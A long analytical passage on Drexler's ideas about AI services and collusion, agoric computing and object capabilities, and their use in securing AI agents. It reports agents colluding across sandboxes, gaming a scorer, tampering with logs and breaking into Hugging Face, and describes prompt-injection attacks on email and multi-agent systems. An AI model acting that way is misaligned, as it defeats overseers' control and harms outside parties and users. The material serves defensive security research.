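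Critics usually object that if twenty superintelligent systems would all gain by cooperating, they will find a way, perhaps by predicting one another's choices without exchanging messages, and that they will be cleverer than the person who designed the obstacles. Drexler thinks critics need something close to a proof before they dismiss such a promising approach. In a comment collected in *All of Eric Drexler's Comments + Replies*, he claims that "intentional diversity can almost guarantee failures of AI-to-AI alignment". That is too confident, because leading models learn from much of the same human writing, so two companies' systems may have more in common than their separate origins suggest. But the critics haven't shown that collusion is inevitable either, and a designer only needs it to be rare enough for people to catch.

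### A language that machines could share

Separate systems also need a way to share what they know. In *QNRs* (2021), Drexler proposed that they use "quasilinguistic neural representations". A large language model stores its knowledge in billions of numbers, which makes mistakes in that knowledge difficult to correct. Drexler noted that one such model had learned the first 824 digits of pi, and he found it implausible that a model's numbers were the best place to store them.

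Drexler wanted to keep such knowledge in a shared external store. Each entry would be a graph, a set of points joined by links, with the links serving as grammar and the points as words. Each point would be an embedding, a list of numbers that puts similar meanings close together. About a hundred numbers can describe a face well, which is very hard to do precisely in words. Drexler (2021) argued in *Language for Intelligent Machines* that since embeddings can stand for any word and graphs for any sentence structure, this medium can express everything ordinary language can, and more. That is correct, but it doesn't show that machines would learn to use the medium well, and he acknowledged that this stronger claim needed a longer argument.

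The safety benefit would come from people being able to inspect and edit the store. If they corrected an entry, every system that relied on the store would then use the new version. People could often translate entries into ordinary language, with some loss of detail. In the worst case Drexler thought plausible, they could identify an entry's topic but understand little of its content.

A reader of *QNR prospects are important for AI alignment research*, Drexler's shorter article on the subject, doubted that this would help much. The reader argued that if a learning system gets good results from representations that people can't understand, keeping them out of the store will only make them turn up in the rest of the system. Drexler replied that the reader was picturing a single agent again. He expected many agents, each with little more knowledge than its task required. This would limit how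 much any one of them could hide, but he still wanted opaque networks for skilled action and fluent conversation, which meant people could inspect what the agents looked up but not how they used it.

Bayesian Investor's *QNR Prospects* (2022) treats the report as an explanation of how AI services could stay competitive once they exceed human ability. So far developers have kept building foundation models, which Drexler hoped systems of this kind would complement or replace. He returned to the subject in 2025 under the name "Large Knowledge Models", and in 2026 he still described separating knowledge from model size as something new advances "promise".

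### Why a thousandfold gain might discourage conflict

Drexler's "Paretotopian" proposal is about the people who control AI. An outcome is a Pareto improvement if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, a talk in London, Drexler (2018) argued that AI could increase production so much that rivals would do better to share the gains than to fight over them.

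His model has two sides dividing a stock of resources, and it values resources by their logarithm, so every doubling is worth the same. If each side starts with half, the results in doublings are:

| Total resources | Each side's gain from an equal split | Gain from taking 90% | Result for the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0 | 0.8 | −2.3 |
| 50% larger | 0.6 | 1.4 | −1.7 |
| 1,000 times larger | 10.0 | 10.8 | +7.6 |

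Taking 90 per cent is always worth 0.8 doublings more than an equal split, but in the last row a greedy side risks losing ten doublings. Suppose a failed attempt leaves the greedy side where it started. If resources grow by half, the attempt is worth making unless it has more than a 59 per cent chance of failing. If they grow a thousandfold, an 8 per cent chance of failure makes it a bad bet.

The result depends on leaders seeing the whole expansion as one decision, as Drexler himself pointed out in a 2024 article with the same title. If growth comes in small steps, each step looks like the second row, and greed is the better strategy. He also accepted that some people want status or power over others, which a bigger total doesn't provide, and that a rival's new wealth can be frightening if the rival might spend it on weapons.

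In 2018 Drexler thought no serious policy discussion could start from a thousandfold expansion. He recommended discussing more modest versions, such as very cheap solar power, and having agreements and plans ready for when reality gave governments "a hard shove". But he was serious about the scale, and told the audience that the billionaires would build starships while the global poor would have only orbital spacecraft.

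### Drexler's work since Oxford

Drexler is now a Senior Research Fellow at RAND Europe, a policy research institute, where he studies the geopolitical effects of advanced AI. According to his *About the Author*, he also advises the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment. The research group Forethought lists him as an affiliate on its page *Eric Drexler*. He has published most of his recent arguments in a newsletter, *AI Prospects*.

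Much of the newsletter is about the fear of a rival's weapons, which the Paretotopian model left out. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World* (2026), a summary of 27 articles that he drafted with the AI system Claude, Drexler argues that no country can be confident of winning an AI race, because nobody knows what rivals have developed in secret or how a conflict between AI systems would go. Countries could instead use AI to produce defences very quickly and in huge numbers. To show that these were defences, they would agree on "structured transparency", in which software with limited access checks for specific threats and reports only what both sides have agreed to reveal. Drexler does not expect governments to adopt this now, but he wants analysts to have the plans ready in case leaders change their minds late in the race.

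But factories able to produce defences that fast could also produce weapons, so inspectors would have to watch the factories as well as the products. *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Drexler has written little about when people might still want agents, how concentrated economic power will become, or how a world with such capable AI could fail.

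Drexler is also more confident than before that AI systems don't have to want anything for themselves. In a November 2025 article, he argued that developers select models for doing tasks well, whereas evolution favoured animals that survived. Henson (2025) forwarded the article, *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, to the Extropians' list, where people had been discussing Drexler's ideas for more than thirty years.

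### Are leading systems services or agents?

In the *Framework*, Drexler wrote that two years of AI development had matched his expectations, with developers combining several models in one system and "agentic" products organising work on a task without pursuing goals of their own. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gave him similar credit in *Import AI 441* (Clark, 2026). Clark thought one of Drexler's most useful ideas was that people would first meet powerful AI as a set of interacting services, not as an inscrutable independent agent.

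Claude Code, which Anthropic launched in February 2025, is a good test case. A programmer gives it a job, and it reads the files, decides what to change, makes the changes and checks them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures the longest tasks such systems can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long a skilled person would need. The figure was about four minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and about twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) estimates that this figure doubles roughly every four months. METR considers its current tests unreliable above sixteen hours.

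Long tasks don't by themselves turn a service into an agent of the kind Drexler argued against. A system that works for twelve hours and then stops still delivers a bounded result in bounded time, which is how Shah defined a service. But it also plans the work and carries it out itself, and open agency was supposed to keep those two roles apart. In his 2023 notes, Drexler called agents built on language models "opaque, unitary" and perhaps not the best starting point for safe AI. His *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025) discusses the spread of agentic products and emphasises those in which one model directs several specialised ones. Such products resemble his proposal, but if an agent that does the whole job alone also counts as a service, it is hard to see what could have proved him wrong.

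Drexler predicted less accurately how developers would build these systems. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* says his report gave the impression that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task in the economy, though it acknowledges that he may not have intended this. In practice, developers mostly adapt foundation models.

### Is AI research being automated piece by piece?

Drexler's prediction about AI research has held up better. In *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, he expects thousands of tools to speed up the research that produces the next tools, with no single system rewriting itself. He gives the early example of software such as Theano, which worked out the derivatives needed to train each new kind of network. Researchers had previously done this by hand, and automating it let far more people join the field.

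The laboratories' own figures fit this pattern. *What does "recursive self-improvement" mean for the technology?*, a 2026 news article, reports Anthropic's claim that Claude wrote more than four-fifths of the code the company published in May, up from "low single-digits" before Claude Code. In September Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February, though the company used its own models to make the ratings. OpenAI announced the same month that it had an "automated research intern" for well-defined tasks that take a skilled person a few days. People still set the priorities and had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

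Projects speed up by less than Claude's share of the code might suggest. If writing code takes half of a project's human work and Claude removes four-fifths of that half, people still have to do 60 per cent of the original work, so a team can finish only about 1.7 times as many projects. Anthropic writes that an AI able to design its own successor is possible but that "we are not there yet".

Experts disagree about how far the automation of AI research will go. *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop at CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, describes some observers who expect full automation and others who see a mundane extension of existing software. CSET concluded that automating AI research could be a source of "major strategic surprise".

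Much of the automation comes from the same general model taking on one research task after another, which doesn't fit Drexler's account. If a single model eventually does nearly all of these tasks, the process will have been gradual, as he expected, but it will have produced something close to the general AI researcher he thought nobody needed. He acknowledges that some people expect everything to collapse into one opaque agent, and he thinks the efforts to prevent this are "probably adequate".

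### Do separate systems stay separate?

In early 2026, people deliberately let tens of thousands of AI agents post on Moltbook, a website where the agents could talk to one another. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 443*, called it the first example to combine that scale with the messiness of the real world. He wondered what would happen once agents could trade with one another or pay people to do jobs for them.

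The more serious case came in July, when OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of computer security problems. OpenAI ran the agents in separate sandboxes, closed environments meant to keep a program away from other systems. The agents still found a way to communicate, and many took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices examining the incident for METR, and published their findings as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) writes that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board from 7 to 13 July. Within four hours, the agents had a way to cheat on every problem in the test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept the cheats, and also tried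 to tamper with logs.

noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* gives the other main figures from the METR report. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI had first reported that the agents were trying to steal solutions. The METR team concluded that they mainly wanted to find out how the scorer worked.

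The agents met few of Drexler's conditions for preventing collusion:

| What makes collusion hard | The agents in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Many participants | Yes, about 1,200 |
| One defector can ruin the scheme | No, about 500 stayed out of the attack and it went ahead |
| Different histories and opposed aims | No, they were copies of similar models taking the same test |
| Limited communication | OpenAI intended this, but the agents got round it |
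| Single decisions that others can't observe | No, they worked together for days |
| Little shared knowledge of the situation | No, the message board spread what they learned |

At least one agent refused to help. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the version posted on LessWrong, quotes reasoning in which the agent called another agent's actions "malicious". In a system built to Drexler's design, that refusal might have exposed the whole scheme, but here it made little difference because the other agents didn't need its help.

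The incident therefore doesn't refute Drexler's claim that sufficiently different systems would find it hard to collude. But he also argued that developers would have practical reasons to create the conditions that make collusion hard, and that the conditions that make it easier were "unnecessary and often undesirable". OpenAI had an ordinary reason to run many similar agents on the same problems, because it wanted to measure how well they did. Developers will often want to run copies, which are easy to make.

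It also counts against his claim that limited tasks don't lead systems to seek more access or power than they need. The agents had a fixed set of problems to solve, and hundreds of them still attacked an outside company to learn about their scores. Drexler does count reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score without doing what its developers wanted, among the real risks. He regards it as an engineering problem, but in this case it led to a break-in.

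The investigation has limits too. OpenAI redacted parts of the report, though the three investigators wrote that the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. A LessWrong reader criticised OpenAI for demanding very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. According to noze, 7 per cent of the transcripts the team examined were spoofed. The spoofing is also a warning about Drexler's shared language, since people may be able to read a record that they can't trust.

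### What would a fair test need?

A fair test would use models from different developers, with as little overlap in training data as possible. Some models would propose answers, and others would be rewarded for finding faults in them. The experimenters would plant faults in advance and give the models an incentive to hide them. They would also run the same test with copies of one model, to measure how much the differences between models helped.

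They could then check whether the critics were independent. If two independent critics each miss or conceal 20 per cent of the planted faults, about 4 per cent should go unreported by both. If that figure is 15 per cent, the second critic adds very little.

The experimenters would also have to search for unauthorised channels, because the sandboxes alone did not keep the agents apart in July. Outside investigators should see the complete logs. METR has asked AI companies to record such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the companies' own findings. Even a good result would apply only to systems about as capable as those tested, so developers would have to repeat the test with each new generation of models.

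## How did a 1988 idea about software markets lead to least-privilege AI?

In 1988 Drexler and the computer scientist Mark S. Miller proposed that programs should trade computing resources with each other. Programs that belong to rivals can trade safely only if none of them can read, alter or use another without permission, so the proposal needed strict rules about access. Markets inside computers never became common, but Miller, who later helped draft the Foresight Guidelines, spent much of his career building the access rules into programming languages. Several recent designs for AI agents use those rules or similar ones.

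The rules are a way to give each program only the access its task needs, a principle called least privilege. Capability researchers often call it "least authority."

### Why should programs pay one another?

Miller and Drexler published three papers in *The Ecology of Computation*, a collection that came out two years after the Foresight Institute was founded. Miller worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto and Drexler at MIT. They called their proposal "agoric" computing, after the agora, the marketplace of a Greek city.

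*Markets and Computation* makes the main case. An operating system controls which program runs next and what stays in memory, usually by fixed rules that its designers chose in advance. Miller and Drexler thought this resembled central planning and would work badly as computers became larger and more varied, because the designers can't know how urgently each program needs memory at a given moment. They argued that prices can carry that information, an idea they took from the economist Friedrich Hayek. They expected nanotechnology to make the problem worse by producing desktop machines more powerful than a billion mainframes of the time.

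One of their examples is the round-robin scheduler, which gives every running process an equal turn on the processor. If two programs run one process each, each gets half the time. If one program splits into nine processes, it gets nine-tenths of the time, and the other runs at a fifth of its previous speed. In a market, the program that split would have to buy the extra time.

Prices would also help a program decide what to keep in memory. Suppose other programs request a result ten times an hour, and computing it costs half a unit. Recomputing it each time costs five units an hour, so the program should store the result as long as storage costs less than that. If memory becomes scarce and the rent rises to six units an hour, the program deletes the result and frees the space for something more valuable.

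In *Incentive Engineering for Computational Resource Management*, Drexler and Miller (1988) worked out how such a market might start, with auctions for processor time and negotiations over storage. Computer time had been auctioned before. CommerceNet repeats a claim that Ivan Sutherland, a pioneer of computer graphics, auctioned time on a shared computer in 1968.

Trade adds overhead, because programs have to keep accounts and compare offers. Miller and Drexler admitted that for small transactions this overhead would outweigh any benefit. They expected computers, like economies, to contain "islands of central direction in a sea of trade". The overhead is probably one reason the idea did not spread. Companies now rent processor time to one another on a huge scale, but inside a single computer the operating system still allocates it.

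*Markets and Computation* also contains an early version of Drexler's later argument about AI services. He and Miller considered a society highly intelligent in the sense that it can do things no single person could, such as building a computer industry, even though the society as a whole typically has no goals. They hoped that a market of specialised programs would be intelligent in the same way. *Comparative Ecology* (Miller and Drexler, 1988) compares markets with biological ecosystems and with Lenat's program EURISKO as ways to produce systems more capable than people can design directly.

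### Why trade needs encapsulation

Suppose one program sells forecasts to another. If the customer can read the seller's code, it can copy the method and stop paying. If a rival can alter the seller's data, the seller can't guarantee what it sells. Each program therefore needs "encapsulation", meaning that others can send it messages but can't read or change its contents. Programmers had already adopted encapsulation to prevent accidents, and Miller and Drexler compared it to property rights.

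A seller also has to control who can contact it. Otherwise even the simplest program would have to check whether the sender of each message was entitled to send it. Miller and Drexler's answer was capability security, under which a program can contact another only if it has obtained the ability to do so in one of a few permitted ways.

They argued that this protection has to be part of the foundations, because security depends on what programs cannot do. If a safe language is built on top of an unsafe system, programs written in that language cannot harm one another, but any program that runs directly on the system can still damage them all. A written instruction not to delete files has the same weakness, since an AI agent can still delete them.

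### What is an object capability?

In his doctoral thesis, *Robust Composition*, Miller (2006) explained the idea with two commands from the Unix operating system, "cp" and "cat", which can both copy one file into another. The "cp" program receives the names of the two files and must open them itself, so it needs permission to open any file the user might name. With "cat", the user's command shell can open the two files and pass the program direct access to them, so "cat" needs no other access.

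In practice, Unix runs both programs with all of the user's access. Miller complained that almost every operating system in common use does the same, even for a game of Solitaire. The game needs a window, some processor time and a place to save the score, but it can also read the user's email and delete files.

An object capability works like the open files that the shell passes to "cat". It is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and gives the right to use it. An "object" here is a piece of software with its own private data, and one object can affect another only by sending a message along a reference. Miller gives his objects human names, and apart from the references that exist when the system starts, an object called Bob can obtain a reference to an object called Carol in only three ways:

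- **Creation:** Bob makes Carol. At first nobody else has a reference to her.
- **Endowment:** Alice, who already has a reference to Carol, makes Bob and builds the reference into him.
- **Introduction:** Alice has references to both Bob and Carol, and sends Bob a message that contains her reference to Carol.

Two unconnected groups of objects can therefore never make contact unless a third object has references to both. If only one object connects them, a security reviewer can concentrate on that object's code instead of reading everything.

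If Alice doesn't want to give Bob full access to Carol, she can give him an object that passes on only some of his messages, such as requests to read a file but not to change it. This is called attenuation. She can also arrange to cut off his access later, using a pattern that David Redell described in 1974. She makes a forwarding object and a switch, gives Bob the forwarder and keeps the switch. Bob's messages reach Carol until Alice turns the switch off.

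Bob could bypass the forwarder if Carol replied with a direct reference to herself. To prevent this, Alice needs a "membrane", which puts a similar forwarder around every reference that passes between Bob and Carol, so that a single switch cuts them all off.

Some researchers had claimed to prove that capability systems could not take access back. Miller and Shapiro replied in *Paradigm Regained* that these proofs covered only the arrangement of permissions. When Alice shuts off the forwarder, Bob still has permission to contact it, and he never had permission to contact Carol. But he can no longer affect Carol, which is what Alice cares about. Miller calls the ability to affect something "authority" to distinguish it from permission.

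Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn described capabilities in 1966, twenty years before the Foresight Institute existed, as part of a design for computers that many people could use at once. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege in 1975. In 1988, Miller and Drexler contributed the argument that a market of programs would need this kind of security.

### The compiler that overwrote the bills

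An accident in the late 1970s at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, led the operating-system designer Norm Hardy to think capabilities were necessary. Hardy tells the story in *The Confused Deputy*, with inessential details changed. Tymshare's compiler, which translated customers' programs for the machine, kept usage statistics in a directory called SYSX, so the company gave it permission to write files there. The billing records were in a file in the same directory. Customers could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one of them typed the name of the billing file. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write in SYSX and let it overwrite the billing records.

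The obvious fixes did not work. Refusing to write to any file in SYSX would have blocked people who had good reason to send output there. Refusing files by name would have meant listing the directory's other sensitive files along with the billing file, and somebody would have had to keep the list up to date. Tymshare added a command that let the compiler choose between its own permission and the customer's, but some programs soon turned out to need more than two kinds of permission.

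Hardy concluded that the compiler acted with permissions from two parties and had no way to keep them apart. Security researchers call permissions "ambient authority" when a program can use them just by naming a resource. With capabilities, the customer would have given the compiler a reference to the output file instead of a name. A customer with no reference to the billing file could not have supplied one, and the compiler would have used a separate reference to write its statistics.

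In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved formally that capabilities and access control are fundamentally different. Some computer scientists had regarded capabilities as just another way of recording the same permissions.

AI agents are confused deputies too, since they act with a user's permissions while reading text from strangers. But capabilities alone help an AI agent less than they would have helped Tymshare. The compiler's code determined which output went to which file, so separate references would have removed the confusion. A language model's next action depends partly on the text it has just read. If it has references to both an inbox and an outgoing mail server, a hostile message may still lead it to use one for the wrong purpose. Designers must therefore limit which references a model has while it reads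 untrusted text, or fix its steps before it reads any.

### From E to JavaScript

Miller describes in his thesis how he and his colleagues turned these ideas into software. They developed Joule, a language for networks of machines, and based its resource management on KeyKOS, a capability-based operating system built by Hardy's company. In the 1990s, Electric Communities combined Joule's ideas with a restricted form of Java to make the first version of the language E, which the company used for a shared virtual world. When the company's plans changed, its board released E to the public. E uses encryption to let a program on one computer hold an unforgeable reference to an object on another.

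The programmer Marc Stiegler used E to build CapDesk, a desktop on which a program starts with very little access. When the user picks a file in the ordinary "open" window, the program gets a reference to that file and no others. The user doesn't have to answer a separate permission question, because choosing the file shows what the program should have.

Miller wrote the thesis at Johns Hopkins University under Jonathan Shapiro, with whom he had written *Paradigm Regained*. He thanks Hardy and Drexler for suggestions about it, so his documented exchange of ideas with Drexler, Foresight's co-founder, lasted at least eighteen years.

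According to sourcecrypto's short profile *Mark Sam Miller*, Miller led the technical design of a "virus-safe computing" project at Hewlett-Packard's laboratories before joining Google, where he designed Caja and sat on the committee that maintains the JavaScript standard. Caja let a web page include a stranger's JavaScript while giving that code only the references the page's owner chose.

Hardened JavaScript takes this further. In ordinary JavaScript, all the code on a page shares certain built-in objects, and any of it can alter them. For example, a malicious package could change how every other package sorts a list. Hardened JavaScript freezes the shared objects and runs each package in a compartment with only the references it receives from outside. Miller had found a similar fault in Java, where shared variables let objects affect one another without any reference between them.

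In 2018 Miller co-founded Agoric, a company that used Hardened JavaScript for contracts on a blockchain. This work brought him back to the 1988 idea of software markets. Agoric republished the three papers and credits them with the concept of software agents that take part in a market for digital assets and computing resources.

Even so, most programs still run with all of their user's access. Habitat Chronicles (2017), a blog by two founders of Electric Communities, attributes this to academic tribalism, engineers' often healthy wariness of new ideas, and people's dislike of being told that they do everything wrong. The founders are not neutral. Another reason may be that existing software relies on broad access and is expensive to rewrite.

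### An email assistant with two kinds of access

Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to summarise this morning's twelve messages. One is from a stranger, who has included a line in tiny white type instructing any AI system that reads it to search the mailbox for bank statements, forward them to an outside address and delete the evidence.

In the first version, the assistant logs in to the user's account, so it can read, search, send and delete messages. When it fetches the messages, the language model receives the user's request and the stranger's line in the same stream of text. If the model treats the line as an instruction, the assistant will search for the statements, send them and delete the copies. The mail server will allow each step because the login is valid.

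In the second version, the mail program makes a new object that can only return the text of those twelve messages. It gives the assistant a reference to this object and a way to show plain text to the user. The hostile line may still confuse the model, but the assistant cannot search the mailbox or send anything. When the summary is finished, the mail program switches the object off.

The attacker can still influence the summary, which might leave out an important message or include an instruction to call a false number for the bank. Restricting the summary to plain text also matters. If it could include web images, the attacker might get the assistant to put private details into an image's address, and the user's computer would send them out when it fetched the image.

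If the user also wants help with replies, the mail program could add an object that sends one reply to the sender of one message. But the stranger could ask for a reply containing the other eleven messages. The mail program could prevent this by starting a separate assistant for each message, though no assistant could then notice that three messages were about the same meeting. Tighter access often means losing some of the help the user wanted.

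An AI system with more access than it needs can do harm even when nobody sends it a hostile message. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. The models could do this only because they could reach systems outside the tests.

### Fixing the plan before reading the message

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, addresses the problem of a model reading hostile text while deciding what to do. It uses two language models, a pattern the programmer Simon Willison had proposed. The first sees only the user's request and writes a short program, for example to find the meeting notes, summarise them and send the summary to Julie. The second reads the notes and writes the summary, but it has no tools. Separate software runs the program. A hostile line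 in the notes can spoil the summary, but it can't add a step that sends the notes to someone else.

CaMeL also tags each piece of data with where it came from and who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains. Before each action, the software checks the tags against a policy. The policy can stop a message that would send the summary to someone who isn't allowed to read the notes.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for AI agents, while completing a comparable share of the tasks. But those tests used one agent at a time. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether several agents are safe together if CaMeL protects each of them.

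They found that the agents are not always safe. In their example, a coordinating agent had to send Julie a summary of some job applications. It got the applications from a database agent and passed the summary to a third agent that could send messages. Someone had planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address. The first two agents correctly treated this instruction as untrusted data. But the coordinator put the summary inside its request to the third agent, which treated everything in a request as trusted, so the third agent wrote a plan that included the extra email.

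Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and untrusted data through separate channels. Attacks in their multi-agent tests succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent when CaMeL protected each agent individually, and never with the separate channels. The fix reduced the number of tasks the agents completed, though only modestly for the strongest models.

The drop from 0.2 per cent to zero matters more than its size suggests, because an average over ready-made attacks is a poor measure of the risk from an opponent who chooses the method, and their example shows that a suitable method exists. In a smaller test, CaMeL blocked a known attack on a database agent in all five attempts. This is weak evidence, because an attack that works 45 per cent of the time would still fail all five attempts about one time in twenty.

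### Giving each agent its own permissions

Programmers often let AI agents edit files and run commands on their computers. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) describes CapScope, a system that restricts these agents. Before any agent opens a file, a language model reads the user's request and the names of the project's files, and predicts what access the job will need. Ordinary software then checks the prediction and sets it as the upper limit on access. When one agent gives part of the job to another, the second agent gets only the access that part needs. CapScope checks every action against the permissions of the agent that attempts it.

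In their opening example, an attacker makes a test print an official-looking notice that a security key has changed and the project needs a new one, which belongs to the attacker. The agent that runs the tests reads the notice but can't edit the project's code. A different agent, which hasn't read the notice, can edit it. A single set of permissions for the whole job would have to allow both running tests and editing code, so it wouldn't stop an agent that had read the notice from changing the key.

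Bouras and colleagues ran 75 trials of each arrangement:

| Arrangement | Attack carried out | Repair completed |
|---|---|---|
| Full access or one policy for all agents (three versions) | 33–47 of 75 | 68–72 of 75 |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 |

CapScope cut successful attacks from roughly half of the trials to 4 per cent, and at worst it completed four fewer repairs. The trials covered only five repair tasks, all in Python, so the results may differ for larger projects.

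*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) puts the restriction into a programming language. The agent acts by writing code in Scala, which Martin Odersky designed. Capabilities are ordinary values in the code, and the compiler tracks which parts of the program can use them. Secret documents arrive in a wrapper that allows only operations with no outside effects. The agent can have a second language model summarise a secret contract, but the compiler rejects code that would put the contents on the internet. Odersky and colleagues assume that the agent's own model may be working for an attacker, whereas CaMeL relies on its first model to write an honest plan. In their experiments, agents wrote code in this restricted form without doing significantly worse at their tasks.

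### Did these designers learn from Miller?

Bouras and colleagues cite Miller and Shapiro and describe hostile instructions as a confused-deputy problem. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) credits Miller with developing capabilities into a unified theory and adopts his rule that an agent can pass on weaker access than it has but never stronger.

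Others reached capabilities by different routes. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026), a design for agents that connect to tools through a common standard, traces capabilities directly to Dennis and Van Horn. Odersky and colleagues use object capabilities much as Miller defined them, but also point to operating systems and computer hardware that use capabilities.

CaMeL is less closely related to Miller's work. Its designers call its tags "capabilities", but the tags describe data, whereas Miller's references grant access. The tags are closer to information-flow control, the field that studies where data came from and where it may go. Bouras and colleagues acknowledge that CapScope isn't a pure object-capability system either, because the model still names files in text and the software looks up whether the model may use them.

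Miller's work on access therefore had a documented influence on AI security in 2026, but capabilities would probably have reached the field without him. The designers who cite him use his access rules but not the market those rules were meant to protect.

### Where least privilege falls short

Somebody has to decide what access a task needs. Odersky and colleagues note that users who are repeatedly asked to approve risky actions get tired and stop paying attention. CapDesk avoids such questions by treating the user's choice of a file as permission, but people use AI agents largely to avoid choosing every file. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) proposes translating a user's plain request into a list of permissions that a person can review, each with limits and an expiry date. It describes detecting ambiguous requests as an open problem. CapScope has a language model make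 the first guess at what access a task needs, and that guess may be too broad or too narrow.

Even a perfect list of permissions doesn't prevent an agent from doing harm with the access it has. An agent that repairs a login system must be able to change that system, so it can also add a back door, whether because a hostile comment misled it or because its training gave it bad aims. Permissions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. An agent that may read a secret and send email can email the secret. The framework for tool-using agents has rules about which tool may follow which, but such rules work only for combinations that somebody anticipated.

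Persuasion is harder to restrict. To illustrate authority, Miller describes a Bob who has no permission to change a password file but can still change it through Alice, who has permission and writes whatever he asks. An AI system that can only show text to a person is in Bob's position, because how much it can do depends on what the person will agree to. Both volunteers in Yudkowsky's first AI-box games agreed to let the AI out, and no rule about references would have stopped them.

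All these designs also depend on the software and hardware beneath them. Odersky and colleagues have to trust the Scala compiler, including a feature that is still experimental. If CapScope lets an agent run a project's tests, those tests can run any code an attacker has put in the project, so CapScope still needs a sandbox. OpenAI's agents got round the separation between their sandboxes in July 2026. David Wagner and Dean Tribble also found many vulnerabilities when they reviewed a web browser that Miller and Stiegler had built in E.

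Miller proposed applying least privilege at every level, from the organisation down to the single object. If each of three levels leaves an attacker a tenth of the access available at the level above, the attacker ends up with a thousandth. He admitted that nobody yet knew how to measure these quantities. The multiplication also assumes that the levels fail independently, but a flaw in the operating system can remove the protection from every program that runs on it.

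## Why does Foresight prefer many secured AI systems to one dominant one?

Foresight's leaders think that any single power able to rule the world, human or machine, would be more dangerous than a balance among many. They expect secure software to help keep that balance, so Miller's work on access rules became part of a plan for AI. Miller, Christine Peterson and Allison Duettmann, Foresight's chief executive, set out the argument in the book *Gaming the Future*, which Foresight put online in 2022.

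Miller, Peterson and Duettmann tried out the book's ideas on a Foresight seminar group. In *Intelligent Cooperation Intro*, they invited people who worked on decentralised technology to monthly talks based on the draft chapters. The Foresight Institute's *Intelligent Cooperation* (2021) lists talks on blockchain governance, private computation and betting markets. Robin Hanson, who had run sessions at the May 2000 weekend, was one of the speakers.

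### The argument

The book's case for many AI systems has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Civilisation already acts as a distributed intelligence. People and institutions together solve problems that none of them could solve alone.
2. It improves through voluntary exchange, because people usually agree only to what they expect to benefit from.
3. Concentrated power is a danger whoever holds it, human or AI.
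4. Secure computing and cryptography can make cooperation possible without a ruler.
5. AI should therefore enter a secured, multipolar order, in which many people, institutions and AI systems hold power and none dominates.

*Welcome New Players*, the AI chapter of the Foresight Institute's book, calls civilisation a superintelligence that is already aligned with human interests, citing as evidence that people increasingly deal with one another by consent. But the chapter also mentions the "atrocities" people commit against animals, and attributes them to the lack of voluntary arrangements between species. Civilisation has mostly served those who can take part in such arrangements, so its record is reassuring only if people can still take part once AI systems do most of the thinking.

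In the revised chapter *Skim the Manual*, Duettmann (2025) explains why a rule of consent might last. She draws on the economist Thomas Schelling's observation that people can often coordinate on an obvious choice without talking. Two armies may settle on a river as their border because each expects the other to accept it. Duettmann thinks dealing by consent has become such a choice. Somebody might gain by breaking the rule once, but would lose more if everyone else stopped keeping it.

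Consent protects only the people whose agreement is required. For example, two landowners can agree to build a factory whose smoke a third person breathes. A person with no good alternative may also consent to a very bad deal.

The Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats* describes a trend called "small kills all", in which cheaper technology lets fewer people do more damage. A world government could try to counter this by watching everyone who handles dangerous technology. But the more power it had, the more it would attract people who want power, and anyone who could blackmail its leaders would control the world. Hanson adds that such a government's collapse could bring down all of civilisation. If one of many powers collapsed, others could take its place.

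Duettmann cites as a precedent the Peace of Westphalia, which ended the Thirty Years' War in 1648. It let outside powers intervene if anyone violated the settlement, so that a coalition could restore the balance. She names Spain and France as the guarantors, but they were France and Sweden. The precedent is also less encouraging than she suggests, because France itself seized the free city of Strasbourg in 1681. A system of mutual guarantees can survive such a breach, but it also needs a way to monitor the guarantors.

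### What would do the ruler's work?

Foresight relies on four main tools. The first is verified software, meaning programs mathematically proven to do what their specifications require. The leading example is seL4, a small program at the core of an operating system that controls access with object capabilities. According to *Uphold Voluntarism*, the revised chapter on computer security, expert attackers made no progress in finding flaws in it. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes how verified software protected an autonomous helicopter from attacks during flight. However, the proof assumes that the hardware works as designed, so a back door built into a chip at the factory could defeat the protection.

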